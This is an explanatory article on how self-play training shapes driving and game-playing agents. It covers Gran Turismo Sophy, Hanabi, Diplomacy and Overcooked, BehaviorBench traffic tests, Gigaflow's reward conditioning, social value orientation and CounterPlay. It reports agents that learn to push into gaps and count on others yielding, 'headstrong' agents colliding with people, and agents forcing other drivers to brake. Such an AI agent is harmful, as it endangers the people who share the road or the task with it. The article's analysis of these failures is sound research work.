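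Four copies of Sophy raced four of the world's best players in July 2021 and lost, scoring 70 points to the humans' 86. Sophy's developers then enlarged the network, changed the training and some of the rewards, and improved the mix of opponents. In October, Sophy won the rematch 104 to 52. It won without ignoring the rules, but it received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, where the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

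Sophy's behaviour depended on people's choices as well as the reward. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, and a committee picked the finalists by watching videos and studying test results, then had test drivers race against them. The start at Sarthe was especially difficult. Eight copies of Sophy could get through the first bends fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when people were in the race. For the October race, the team used a gentler policy for the first 2,100 metres, but one Sophy car still collided with a human driver there and slid off the track.

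Wurman and colleagues found that training Sophy only against copies of itself wasn't enough. Before a difficult corner, a person may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. A copy never does this, so a Sophy that has followed only copies isn't prepared for it and runs into the person's car. Sophy can't learn from the collision penalty to leave more room if early braking hardly ever happens in training. The team therefore added earlier versions of Sophy and the game's slower built-in drivers as opponents.

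## Why can training against copies make an agent depend on others giving way?

Gran Turismo Sophy ran into human drivers who braked early because it had trained against copies of itself, which never did. The equivalent mistake on a public road is to count on the other driver to give way. An agent that practises only with copies can make this mistake for years of simulated driving without being penalised, because the copies give way.

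### Two good rules that clash

In an invented game, two cars reach a narrow gap at the same moment, one from a main road and one from a side road. Each car either goes or waits, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the points for one car.

| | Other car waits | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **This car goes** | 1 | −10 |
| **This car waits** | 0 | 0.8 |

If everyone follows the rule "side road first", the car from the side road gets 1 and the other gets 0.8. A car that comes from each road equally often averages 0.9, as it would under "main road first". Both rules are *equilibria*, which means no driver can gain by breaking the rule alone. A car that goes when it should wait gets −10 instead of 0.8, and a car that waits when it should go gets 0 instead of 1.

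Suppose a car that learned "side road first" meets one that learned "main road first". If the first car comes from the side road, both go and crash. If it comes from the main road, both wait. Each car averages −5, although each drives perfectly with copies of itself.

Chance can decide which rule a group of copies learns. If the other car waits with probability $p$, the two choices are worth

$$\text{going} = p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10, \qquad \text{waiting} = 0.8(1-p)$$

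Going is better if $p$ is above about 0.915. Suppose that early in training, cars from the side road happen to wait 93 percent of the time and cars from the main road 90 percent. A car on the main road then gets an average reward of 0.23 by going and 0.06 by waiting, so it learns to go more often. A car on the side road gets −0.1 by going and 0.08 by waiting, so it learns to wait more often. Each change reinforces the other, until cars from the main road always go first. If the two percentages had started the other way round, cars from the side road would have ended up going first. The traffic code doesn't affect which cars learn to go first, much as with the stop lines in Tartu.

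### A habit that pays while others yield

The same payoffs can produce aggressive driving, even though the reward includes no bonus for forcing others to give way. If the other cars wait 99 percent of the time, a car that always goes averages 0.89 per meeting, and one that always waits averages less than 0.01. Training therefore teaches the car to go. If it then meets people who wait only 90 percent of the time, always going averages −0.1, and one meeting in ten ends in a crash instead of one in a hundred.

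A heavier crash penalty helps only if crashes happen in training. With a penalty of 1,000, going would still be the better choice if the other cars waited more than 99.9 percent of the time. If they always waited, no penalty would make a difference, because the car would never receive it.

The game leaves out that real drivers check whether the other car is slowing down before they commit themselves. An agent could learn to check too. But if its copies always yield in a certain situation, it gains nothing by checking there, so it may never develop the habit. Experiments can test whether trained agents end up like this, and researchers ran the first ones in games.

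### Why did Go and chess hide the problem?

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play's success at Go doesn't carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, a program plans for the strongest reply. In the paper's small example, it picks a move that guarantees 3 points. If the person then makes a mistake, it gets 7. In a cooperative game, the program picks the move that leads to 8 points if the partner responds well. If the partner responds badly, both get 1, the worst possible result.

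The board game Diplomacy contains both situations. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA, trained by self-play, with no human games, on versions in which the players can't talk. In a two-player version, where one side's gain is the other's loss, DORA beat top human players. Its average score over 26 games was 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

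The full game has seven players, who need temporary alliances to make progress. An attack often succeeds only if a second unit supports exactly that attack, so several plans may work equally well as long as everyone involved follows the same one. Bakhtin and colleagues had one agent play against six copies of another. One of the agents used as an opponent, SearchBot, had learned from human games. A player as good as the other six would score one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

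| Single player | The other six | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA had some success against unfamiliar agents, scoring 22.8 percent against six copies of DipNet, an older agent that also learned from human games, but SearchBot scored 49.4 percent against the same opponents. The last two rows of the table are more striking because they involve the same method and differ only in the random numbers used in training. Bakhtin and colleagues think this suggests that each run may settle on a different equilibrium.

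The starting point of training also affects which opponents an agent plays well against. An agent that began with networks trained on human games, and then improved through self-play, scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots but 3.2 percent against six DORAs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a later system that kept self-play close to human play throughout training.

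In one respect the danger is greater in Diplomacy than on the road, because the six other players gain when the seventh does badly, whereas two drivers who misunderstand each other both lose.

### Partners from another training run

In the card game Hanabi, nobody benefits from a misunderstanding, because the players work together to build stacks of coloured cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and has to rely on hints, which are scarce. It therefore helps to give a hint an extra meaning, as long as the partner knows that meaning.

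In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents to play the card game Hanabi, using one self-play method but varying the network's design and the random starting point. The agents scored 23.97 on average when playing with themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. Some had learned private codes, like Vinitsky's blinker code. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

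The researchers illustrate the problem with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Copies that train together settle on one of the nine and score the full point. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine on average, so their average score is about 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both tell apart from the rest.

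Other-play, the method in the paper's title, pushes agents toward such choices. During training, it gives each player a different shuffling of labels that don't affect the rules, such as the colours in Hanabi, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. The method raised the score when separately trained agents played together from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

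This idea has limits in driving. Hu and colleagues give driving on the left or the right as an example of a choice that two strangers can't settle by reasoning. People in each country settled it long ago, so an agent that treats left and right as interchangeable ignores the local convention it needs to know.

Self-play doesn't always lead to private codes. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent that learned by self-play from a text description of the game and scored about as well with partners from other training runs as with itself. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) addresses the problem in the task instructions it gives to agents that write game-playing programs. It warns them against "a private convention" and notes that the program with the best self-play score may not be the best partner.

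*Nocturne* (2022), a paper presenting a driving simulator, includes an early test of whether agents from five separate training runs could drive together. Agents from one run controlled half the cars in each scene, and agents from another controlled the rest. Over 100 scenes per pair of runs, mixing them caused no apparent trouble. But these agents often failed in scenes with a lot of interaction, even with others from the same run. The paper warns that incompatible habits may appear only once agents are skilled enough to handle such scenes.

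### What happens when the partner is a person?

An agent that plays well with agents from other training runs can still play badly with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents. With an agent trained by ordinary self-play, people scored 9.15 on average, and 85 percent of the games ended early because the pair had made too many mistakes. With an other-play agent, they scored 15.75, and 45 percent of the games ended early. Yet the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so it would have passed a test like the one in *Nocturne*.

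*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern for other-play agents in three-player Hanabi. They scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with separately trained agents and 12.18 with Clone Bot, an agent that imitates human players.

Carroll and colleagues studied movement in a shared space, which is closer to driving. They built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, fetch plates and deliver soup. Sixty people each played with one of three agents. One agent had trained by self-play, another within a small population of agents, and the third with a simple model of human play based on recorded games.

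The third agent earned significantly more with people than either of the others, but the researchers had excluded many games in which people mostly tested or obstructed the agent they were playing with. When they put those games back, the third agent's advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.06$).

The behaviour most relevant to driving appeared in a ring-shaped kitchen. For each part of the task, the self-play agents usually acted as if both cooks would go round in one particular direction. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them, and kept colliding until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues call these agents "headstrong". In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of two pots and waited there for soup while the person filled the other.

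People gradually worked out what the agents were going to do and kept out of their way. The researchers suspect that this is why self-play agents did less badly with people than with a simulated partner that couldn't adapt. On the road, other drivers giving way like this could make an aggressive driver look competent.

Unusual behaviour by people can also bring an agent to a standstill. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people left plates on several counters, agents stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, even though they could still make soup. For *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), researchers watched 25 people play and found that the self-play convention was the best fit in only half of the situations where different conventions call for different moves.

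Carroll and colleagues suggested that agents might learn more general habits if they trained in many kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which this helped self-play agents work with people, but its own tests show that such training doesn't always prevent private habits. In one game, two agents had to meet at one of two places. Self-play agents that had trained with many arrangements of these places coped with new arrangements but did worse with new partners. Gigaflow's 128 map variants may therefore stop a policy from memorising junctions without stopping it from relying on its copies.

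### Eight kinds of traffic

For driving, the most thorough test of this kind is BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026. It puts one tested car into eight kinds of traffic:

- IDM cars
- self-play agents with a simple reward
- the imitation model SMART
- human replay
- aggressive, normal or cautious versions of one reward-conditioned policy
- a mixture of these three versions

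The scenes are the two sets already used for the realism scores, 1,000 random and 1,000 interactive. To build the interactive set, the researchers ranked Waymo's recordings mainly by how many paths crossed, how long cars spent within three seconds of a collision, and how much the recorded driver had to brake or steer near others. A scene counted half as much if the driver didn't have to turn or change lanes.

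The benchmark score for one scene is

$$S = A\,(0.2\,c + 0.5\,h + 0.3\,m)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the car reaches its destination without leaving the road or causing a collision, and 0 otherwise. The other letters rate comfort ($c$), how well the car lines up with its lane ($h$) and how close it stays to the middle ($m$), each from 0 to 1. The researchers multiply the average over all scenes by 100.

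The table shows results for the self-play policy with the simple reward. Scores are averages over three training runs. The collision figures come from a more detailed breakdown, in which the scores are up to three points higher than those in the table.

| Surrounding traffic | Score, interactive scenes | At-fault collisions, interactive scenes | Score, random scenes | At-fault collisions, random scenes |
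|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own kind | 59 | 0.5% | 65 | 0.3% |
| SMART | 47 | 4.6% | 57 | 1.7% |
| Aggressive | 46 | 3.6% | 58 | 0.9% |
| IDM | 45 | 4.0% | 58 | 1.4% |
| Normal | 43 | 5.0% | 55 | 1.7% |
| Mixture | 43 | 5.0% | 55 | 2.1% |
| Cautious | 40 | 5.1% | 52 | 3.3% |
| Human replay | 37 | 21.2% | 53 | 9.5% |

Among copies of itself, the car scored only 59, but it reached its destination in 97 percent of scenes. Most of the lost points were for rough driving, which the simple reward doesn't discourage. Among IDM cars, it arrived in only 80 percent of scenes. At-fault collisions account for just 4 percentage points of that shortfall. In about 15 percent of scenes, the car either ran out of time or had a collision that didn't count as its fault under the scoring rule.

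Self-play traffic is easier to drive in, which explains some of the difference. PDM, a planner that follows hand-written rules, caused collisions in 0.9 percent of interactive scenes with self-play traffic and 1.7 percent with IDM traffic. But the self-play policy's rate was eight times as high with IDM traffic as with self-play traffic, which is too large an increase for easier traffic alone to explain.

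Imitation doesn't solve the problem either. When SMART was the tested driver, it caused collisions in 4.3 percent of interactive scenes if the other cars also ran SMART, and in 14.3 percent if they ran IDM. The self-play policy depends heavily on driving among cars like those it trained with, but it still had the best score on the interactive scenes in seven of the eight kinds of traffic, excluding a hybrid planner that the researchers built.

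### Is the missing ingredient really giving way?

The results with IDM fit the gap game, since a car that cuts across IDM traffic and counts on it to make room will sometimes hit something. The results with cautious traffic are harder to explain this way. The self-play policy caused more collisions with cautious drivers than with aggressive ones, even though cautious drivers yield the most and a policy that relies on others yielding should do well among them.

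One possible reason is that cautious cars stop where a copy would have kept moving. In one published example, a cautious car stays at the entrance to a junction for the whole scene. Driving into a stationary car counts as an at-fault collision. BehaviorBench doesn't record which collisions happened because someone failed to yield, so it shows that the agent depends on familiar behaviour in general, and giving way is probably only part of that behaviour.

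Agents trained without self-play can also develop this dependence. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents only against replayed human traffic. These agents caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 percent when they drove among copies of themselves. It seems an agent can come to rely on whatever traffic it trains with, and self-play with a fixed reward provides only one kind at a time.

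### Can anyone drive fairly among recordings?

The 21.2 percent figure, the most alarming in the table, needs the most caution because replayed cars can't react. If the tested car reaches a merge two seconds before the recorded driver did, the car that would have let it in keeps following its recorded path. Cornelisse and colleagues note that some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that no driver could avoid them.

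The fault rule removes only some of these cases. BehaviorBench doesn't count a collision as the tested car's fault if the car was standing still or, in most cases, if it was hit from behind. But the tested car is at fault if it runs into a vehicle ahead, and the published rule makes no exception for a vehicle that has just pulled in front of it.

The result also varies a lot between studies. In randomly chosen scenes with human replay, the bare self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues caused collisions in 2.1 percent of cases, compared with 9.5 percent in BehaviorBench. One possible reason is that Cornelisse and colleagues' reward weighted arriving and crashing equally, whereas Distelzweig and colleagues gave 2 points for arriving and a basic penalty of 0.5 for crashing.

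The 21.2 percent figure is therefore closer to a measure of how often the car needs someone else to react, which is useful as a sign of abusive driving. It doesn't forecast how often the car would crash among people, because many of them would brake.

Testing in IDM traffic partly addresses the objection that recorded cars can't react, because IDM cars can brake. The self-play policy's at-fault rate was much lower in IDM traffic than with replay, but still far above its rate among copies of itself.

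### Does more training help?

Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at different points during training, up to 100 billion steps. Every version had a collision rate near zero among copies of itself, but among IDM cars the rate was about ten times as high and didn't improve steadily with training. When they repeated the test with a richer reward, modelled on Gigaflow's and including comfort and lane keeping, the gap between the two kinds of traffic was even wider.

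We would expect this from the gap game, because more practice with the same partners provides no new information about strangers. But the test was smaller than Gigaflow's training run. At a tenth of a second per step, its 100 billion steps amount to about 317 years of driving, roughly a thirtieth of Gigaflow's total.

One remedy is to use the self-play policy less. In the hybrid planner, PDM normally drives, and the self-play policy takes over only when PDM can't find an acceptable path. The program then simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the best. On the interactive scenes, this reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0 to 0.8 percent with IDM traffic and from 21.2 to 11.5 percent with human replay.

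Distelzweig and colleagues think Gigaflow narrowed the gap in another way, through reward conditioning, which exposes the policy to many driving styles among its own copies. They call this approach highly effective but note that it requires very long training and replaces the search for the right reward with a search for the right range of weights.

BehaviorBench couldn't test this directly because Apple's system, Gigaflow, is closed, but other evidence is encouraging. On the nuPlan test, where IDM controls the other cars, Gigaflow scored 93.8, while a simple-reward self-play policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained on nuPlan's own maps scored 67. Some of that difference comes from comfort, on which the second policy scored only 39 out of 100.

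Reward conditioning helped less on a smaller scale. In BehaviorBench, the normal version of the reward-conditioned policy caused collisions in 3.7 percent of interactive scenes with IDM traffic, only slightly fewer than the 4.0 percent for the policy with the simple reward. Gigaflow also trained for far longer and randomised much more than the reward, including the maps and how vehicles respond to their controls, so its better results can't be attributed to varied driving styles alone.

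## Does training among varied drivers produce considerate ones?

Gigaflow still trains an agent among copies of itself, but makes the copies behave differently. With reward conditioning, one network can drive a hurried car, a careless one and a timid one on the same street, and each has to cope with the others. This should prepare an agent for inconsiderate drivers, but whether it also makes the agent considerate depends on what its reward includes.

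### How one network becomes many drivers

Gigaflow's agents draw their reward weights before each drive and keep them until it ends. One car might draw a crash weight of 2.8 and a red-light weight of 0.9, while another might draw 0.1 and 0.2. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the policy 12 such settings, most of which vary. Some have little to do with caution, such as a preferred position slightly left or right of the lane's centre, or how close the car must pass to a waypoint (2 to 12 metres).

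In simplified form, the reward of agent $i$ at each step is

$$R_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, r_{i,k}$$

where $r_{i,k}$ records what happened to that agent (for example, −1 for crossing a stop line on red) and $w_{i,k}$ is the weight it drew for that event. The policy receives the weights as part of its input. For running the same red light, the first car loses 0.9 points and the second loses 0.2, so training makes running it less likely when the input contains a high weight. After training, the designers can select a style by entering the weights they want.

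An agent can't see other agents' weights, so it can't tell from its input whether an approaching car will brake for a red light. The cars' physical limits also vary, with top speeds between 48 and 108 km/h.

To find out which settings matter most, the researchers drew 200 random sets of weights, ran each on scenes from nuPlan and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained the most variation, followed by the required closeness to waypoints. The other four settings in the top six concerned lane keeping, comfort and direction. Neither the crash weight nor the red-light weight made the top six. In these scenes, the drivers differed more in where they drove than in how much risk they took. Crash weights may matter more in close encounters, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

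### Drivers who don't look

Even a careless agent is a skilled driver, because it uses the same network as the careful ones. Gigaflow therefore adds two kinds of erratic driver. Up to 5 percent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply at random moments before driving on. Otherwise they drive normally, and neither their own input nor their neighbours' shows that they are impaired. The designers leave these agents' drives out of the training data, so the network learns from meeting erratic drivers without being trained to drive like them.

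If 20 neighbours are in view, and inattentive drivers and drivers who brake at random are both as common as the limits allow, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one neighbour is inattentive and an 88 percent chance that at least one brakes at random.

The stated aim is a defensive driver that "does not require cooperation of other traffic participants to ensure safety". An agent trained with copies of itself that always yield never learns that pushing in can cause a crash. Adding erratic drivers addresses this weakness. If one neighbouring driver in a hundred isn't looking when the agent pushes in, one attempt in a hundred ends in a crash, and the agent can learn from the penalty.

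An agent could achieve this aim and still be rude. It might force a nearby driver to brake whenever it had enough room to avoid a crash if that driver didn't brake.

### Do shared parameters mean shared interests?

Interconnects makes a stronger claim in the notes it published with the Vinitsky interview. It compares Gigaflow to a world full of copies of yourself, some in a rush and others patient, and says this lets training "optimize for a sort of global utility across the entire population". If that were right, an agent would have a reason to let others in, because their gains would count as its own.

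But Gigaflow's agents share a network, not a reward. Leaving aside the limits that the training algorithm puts on each change, an update moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i, w_i)$$

The last part is the direction that makes agent $i$'s action $a_i$ more likely, given its observation $o_i$ and weights $w_i$. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ measures how much better than expected things went for agent $i$ alone. An update that maximised everyone's total reward would multiply each action by the advantages of all the agents:

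$$\sum_i \Big(\sum_j \hat{A}_j\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i, w_i)$$

Suppose one car pushes into a gap and gains 0.05 points, while the car behind brakes hard and loses 0.20. Under the first formula, pushing in becomes more likely, and the loss affects only what the network learns to do when it is the car behind. Under the second, the gain and loss add up to −0.15, so pushing in becomes less likely. Gigaflow uses the first formula, so the same network learns both to push into gaps and to guard against cars that do.

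An invented game shows where this can lead. Two cars approach a bottleneck, and each either queues or jumps the queue. The table gives one car's points.

| | Other car queues | Other car jumps |
|---|---|---|
| **This car queues** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **This car jumps** | 1 | 0.75 |

A car earns more by jumping whatever the other car does, but two cars that both jump get 0.75 each, instead of the 0.9 they would get if both queued. The update credits each car with the result of its own choice, taking the other car's choice as given. It therefore favors jumping even among copies, which end up behaving alike and would all be better off queueing.

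The researchers' descriptions fit this reading. The Gigaflow paper models traffic as a game among agents with conflicting goals, each optimising its own performance. In the interview, Vinitsky calls driving a general-sum game, in which the players' interests need not align.

### Putting other people's rewards into the sum

Designers who want an agent to take others into account can include this in its reward. A common way to do so comes from social psychology. *Social value orientation* describes how someone weighs their own gains against another person's, expressed as an angle $\varphi$:

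$$U = \cos\varphi \cdot r_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \cdot r_{\text{other}}$$

When $\varphi$ is 0 degrees, only the agent's own reward counts. At 45 degrees both rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other's counts. In the queueing game, a car facing one that queues does better by queueing too if $0.9\cos\varphi + 0.9\sin\varphi$ is greater than $\cos\varphi + 0.7\sin\varphi$, which is true above about 27 degrees. If the other car jumps the queue, queueing is better even at 11 degrees. A moderately selfish driver would therefore still queue.

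Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated this angle for human drivers from how they drove. Including the angle in predictions of the drivers' paths reduced errors by 25 percent, which suggests that people differ in this respect and that the difference shows in their driving.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) built a similar idea into training, in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*. Each simulated car maximises a mixture of its own reward and the average reward of the cars near it, with an angle setting the balance. A second level of training adjusts the distribution of angles to raise a global utility, the total reward of all the cars. In tests that included roundabouts, junctions and bottlenecks, the method outperformed the other multi-agent methods compared. The cars also developed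 varied social behaviour that made the whole group safer.

Such an agent can consider only what the designers include in its neighbours' rewards. If a neighbour loses points for hard braking, the agent has a reason not to cause it. But if a frightening close pass doesn't lower the neighbour's reward, even an agent at 90 degrees has no reason to keep its distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues addressed this more directly by including the comfort of people in other vehicles in the car's own reward.

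### Concern or deterrence?

Without such terms, an agent may still give way because it loses points for crashing. We can distinguish this deterrence from concern for others by reducing the agent's own crash penalty. An agent that gives way out of concern should still do so.

Consider an agent in slow traffic with Gigaflow's rewards and discounting. It can push into a gap at 2 metres per second or wait 10 seconds for a safe one. Reaching its destination is worth 1 point, a crash ends the trip, and waiting costs about 0.033 points. If the crash weight is $w$, and we ignore the smaller rewards, pushing in pays as long as the risk of a crash is

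$$p < \frac{0.033}{1.2 + w}$$

The agent accepts a crash risk of up to 0.8 percent at the highest crash weight, 3, and up to 2.7 percent at a weight of 0. If one neighbour in a hundred fails to brake, the agent with a weight of 3 waits, while the agent with a weight of 0 goes. If the neighbour is certain to brake, both agents push in because there is no risk. The more careful agent holds back to protect itself from a crash, which benefits the neighbour only when their interests coincide.

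Experiments also show that driving behavior depends on these weights. In Tartu, pairs of cars that included one with a very low crash weight collided about four times as often as other pairs. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one reward-conditioned policy in three styles on the interactive scenes of BehaviorBench, averaging over its eight kinds of traffic.

| Driving style | Benchmark score | At-fault collisions |
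|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 | 3.75% |
| Halfway between | 64.2 | 4.03% |
| Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.38% |

At-fault collisions were about a sixth higher with the aggressive style than with the normal one. This test is less exact than the one in Tartu, because the styles differ in comfort, lane position and target speed as well as safety. The benchmark score also rose, because the more aggressive car reached its destination more often and the benchmark has no penalty for making other vehicles brake.

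Deterrence is enough in many situations, and plenty of people drive carefully partly because they fear crashes, fines and higher insurance premiums. Deterrence fails when the agent can inconvenience or endanger someone else at no risk to itself, for instance by making a pedestrian step back or a cyclist swerve.

### Who pays for a crash on the highway?

Deterrence also depends on which driver receives the penalty. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues trained a single policy to drive cars and articulated trucks at up to 40 metres per second (144 km/h). Each agent receives a target speed, a vehicle type with its dimensions, and a number between 0.1 and 1 that scales how strongly it can accelerate and brake. The drivers therefore differ in their target speeds and their vehicles' capabilities, rather than in how much they mind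 a crash.

When two vehicles collide, only the one at fault is penalised. A vehicle is at fault if its position is more than half the other vehicle's length behind the other's position, measured along the other's direction of travel. If neither is that far behind, both are penalised.

This gives drivers a strong reason to keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. But if a car cuts in just in front of a truck and the truck hits it, only the truck is penalised, even though the car caused the danger. Qiu and colleagues found the fault rule important for stable training and good performance. However, when the developers of Gran Turismo Sophy tried to penalise only the driver at fault, stewards judged the resulting racing much too aggressive.

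The highway policy trained on generated scenes and then drove in 512 recorded scenes from German motorways, each with at least one lane change. It reached its goal without causing a collision 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.6 percent for an earlier self-play method trained on the same generated scenes. Over five seconds, its positions were on average 2.44 metres from those of the recorded drivers, compared with 6.57 metres for the earlier method. In a separate comparison with recorded highway traffic, its paths were 13 percent closer to the real ones than IDM's on one statistical measure of distance.

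These results show that varied self-play can produce competent highway traffic, but they don't show that the variety is responsible. The researchers removed three other components one at a time, including the gradual increase in difficulty, and the success rate fell to between 84 and 92 percent. Their published comparisons don't include a version in which every agent has the same settings. They also didn't measure how often a vehicle made others brake.

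### When everyone waits

An agent that expects some neighbours to ignore it can also become too hesitant. In the slow-traffic example, the careful agent waits 10 seconds rather than accept a 1 percent risk. If the driver opposite does the same, both may still be waiting after 10 seconds.

Wei and colleagues set out to improve a policy trained by reward-conditioned self-play for 100 billion steps. Its main weakness seems to be hesitation. At the normal setting, it ran out of time in 23.1 percent of drives on the interactive scenes and 18.5 percent on the random ones. These timeouts account for about three quarters of its failures. In one published example it nearly stops for no good reason, and in another it barely moves before a right turn.

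Not all of these cases are deadlocks. In these nine-second drives, a car that waits three seconds longer than the recorded driver can fail without doing anything unsafe or unusual. The normal setting also has a lower target speed than the aggressive one, so some of the timeouts may be due to slower driving.

*CounterPlay* trains the policy further by retrying failed drives in other styles. The program first uses the critic's estimates to find where the drive began to go wrong. For example, if the estimate peaked at 0.8 and had fallen to 0.2 by the time of the failure, the program goes back to the last saved moment when the estimate was at least 0.5, halfway between the two.

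From there it runs the original style again, along with five retries that range from cautious to aggressive. The other cars keep their own styles and react to what the retrying car does. A retry qualifies only if the car reaches its destination without crashing or leaving the road. No other vehicle may crash or leave the road either, unless the same thing happened to it at least as early in the original run. The best retry must then meet these conditions again with fresh random choices. The search found a suitable retry for 41 percent of the moments it tried, and 88 percent of those passed the second check. The policy then learns to drive at its normal setting as it did in the retries that passed both checks.

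This extra training took 1 billion steps, or 1 percent of the original amount. It turned 45.9 percent of the timeouts on the interactive scenes into successful drives, compared with 4.9 percent for the same amount of ordinary self-play. The table compares several ways of using the extra training, with every policy driving at the normal setting.

| Extra training | Score, interactive scenes | At-fault collisions |
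|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 3.75% |
| More self-play | 58.7 | 2.17% |
| Copying the policy's own cautious style | 61.2 | 1.86% |
| Copying its own aggressive style | 65.4 | 4.46% |
| *CounterPlay* | 66.6 | 2.57% |

Copying the aggressive style alone achieves about 85 percent of *CounterPlay*'s improvement over additional self-play, so much of the policy's weakness was hesitation. The search also teaches the policy when to go, which makes the at-fault collision rate much lower than with copying alone. The search needs the full range of styles to work well. The score was 57.0 with only cautious retries and 65.8 with only aggressive ones, which also led to more at-fault collisions than the full method. Additional self-play produced slightly fewer collisions than *CounterPlay*, but its cars reached their destinations less often.

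The rule about harm to neighbours is only a small step towards considerate driving, because it counts only crashes and road departures. A retry can qualify even if it cuts in and forces another car to brake hard, or makes a whole queue wait. Among otherwise equal retries, the program picks the one that arrives earliest. Wei and colleagues didn't measure what happens to the neighbours after training, and they name this as a next step.

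Vinitsky told Interconnects about a more ordinary way out of a standoff. Because Gigaflow's rewards are soft, he said, an agent kept waiting at a stop sign for a very long time will start nudging forward and break the right-of-way rules. People do this too, and it often works because other drivers notice and let them go.

### Is there a measurable benefit?

If practising with copies of itself teaches an agent to interact well, that agent should have an advantage over one trained only among vehicles that follow recordings or formulas. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the car maker Xiaomi, compares the two directly. Its main policy trained by reinforcement learning while controlling one car, among vehicles that either replayed recorded movements or followed the IDM formula. In the self-play version, the policy also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles.

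Across six nuPlan tests, the single-car policy averaged 93.01 points and the self-play policy 93.11, and each scored higher in three of the six. Three other self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. Two of them added disturbances, including cars ahead that suddenly braked to a stop, much like Gigaflow's random brakers. The disturbances did not consistently help. They lowered the average from 93.11 to 92.29 in one comparison and raised it from 92.24 to 92.40 in the other, where both versions also used data augmentation.

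The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the self-play version received twice as many updates but ran a quarter as many simulated worlds at once. Every copy also had the same reward, so the comparison only tests self-play without varied driving styles. Still, it shows that a policy can do very well on nuPlan without practising against a copy of itself.

The Xiaomi team attributes the lack of a clear gain to the benchmark, in which the other cars follow IDM or recordings and don't respond as real drivers would. The team uses self-play for the version it runs on real roads because it expects self-play to produce more natural interactions. That expectation is reasonable, but the nuPlan scores can't confirm it.

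Another experiment in *DriveZero* shows that better conduct can come with a lower score. Adding a penalty for running red lights reduced violations from 3.88 to 2.03 percent but lowered all six nuPlan scores by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. A car that delayed itself to let others in could also lose points, because nuPlan rewards a car's progress and gives it no credit for being considerate to other drivers.

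## Can a little human data correct what self-play gets wrong?

A penalty for running red lights made the Xiaomi policy run fewer of them, but someone first had to think of that penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues published a different remedy in June 2026. They kept the reward as simple as possible and, while the policy practised driving among copies of itself, also trained it to match a small sample of human driving more closely.

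### Thirty minutes at the wheel

The agents gain 1 point for arriving and lose 1 for crashing or leaving the road, but the reward doesn't cover speed, following distance or right of way. It is also discounted by a factor of 0.99 every tenth of a second, so an arrival loses almost 10 percent of its value with each second of delay. Agents trained by self-play alone therefore rush through narrow gaps and finish in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for agents trained with the human sample.

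The sample is 200 nine-second Waymo recordings. From each recording, the researchers used only the path of Waymo's own car, which a trained person was driving, because the recorded positions of the surrounding cars are less accurate. They worked out which simulator movement would reproduce each tenth of a second of the drive, and trained a network to predict these movements from the car's surroundings. They then froze this network, which they call the *anchor*.

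A second network learns to drive by self-play, starting from random behaviour. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_o\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o))\big]$$

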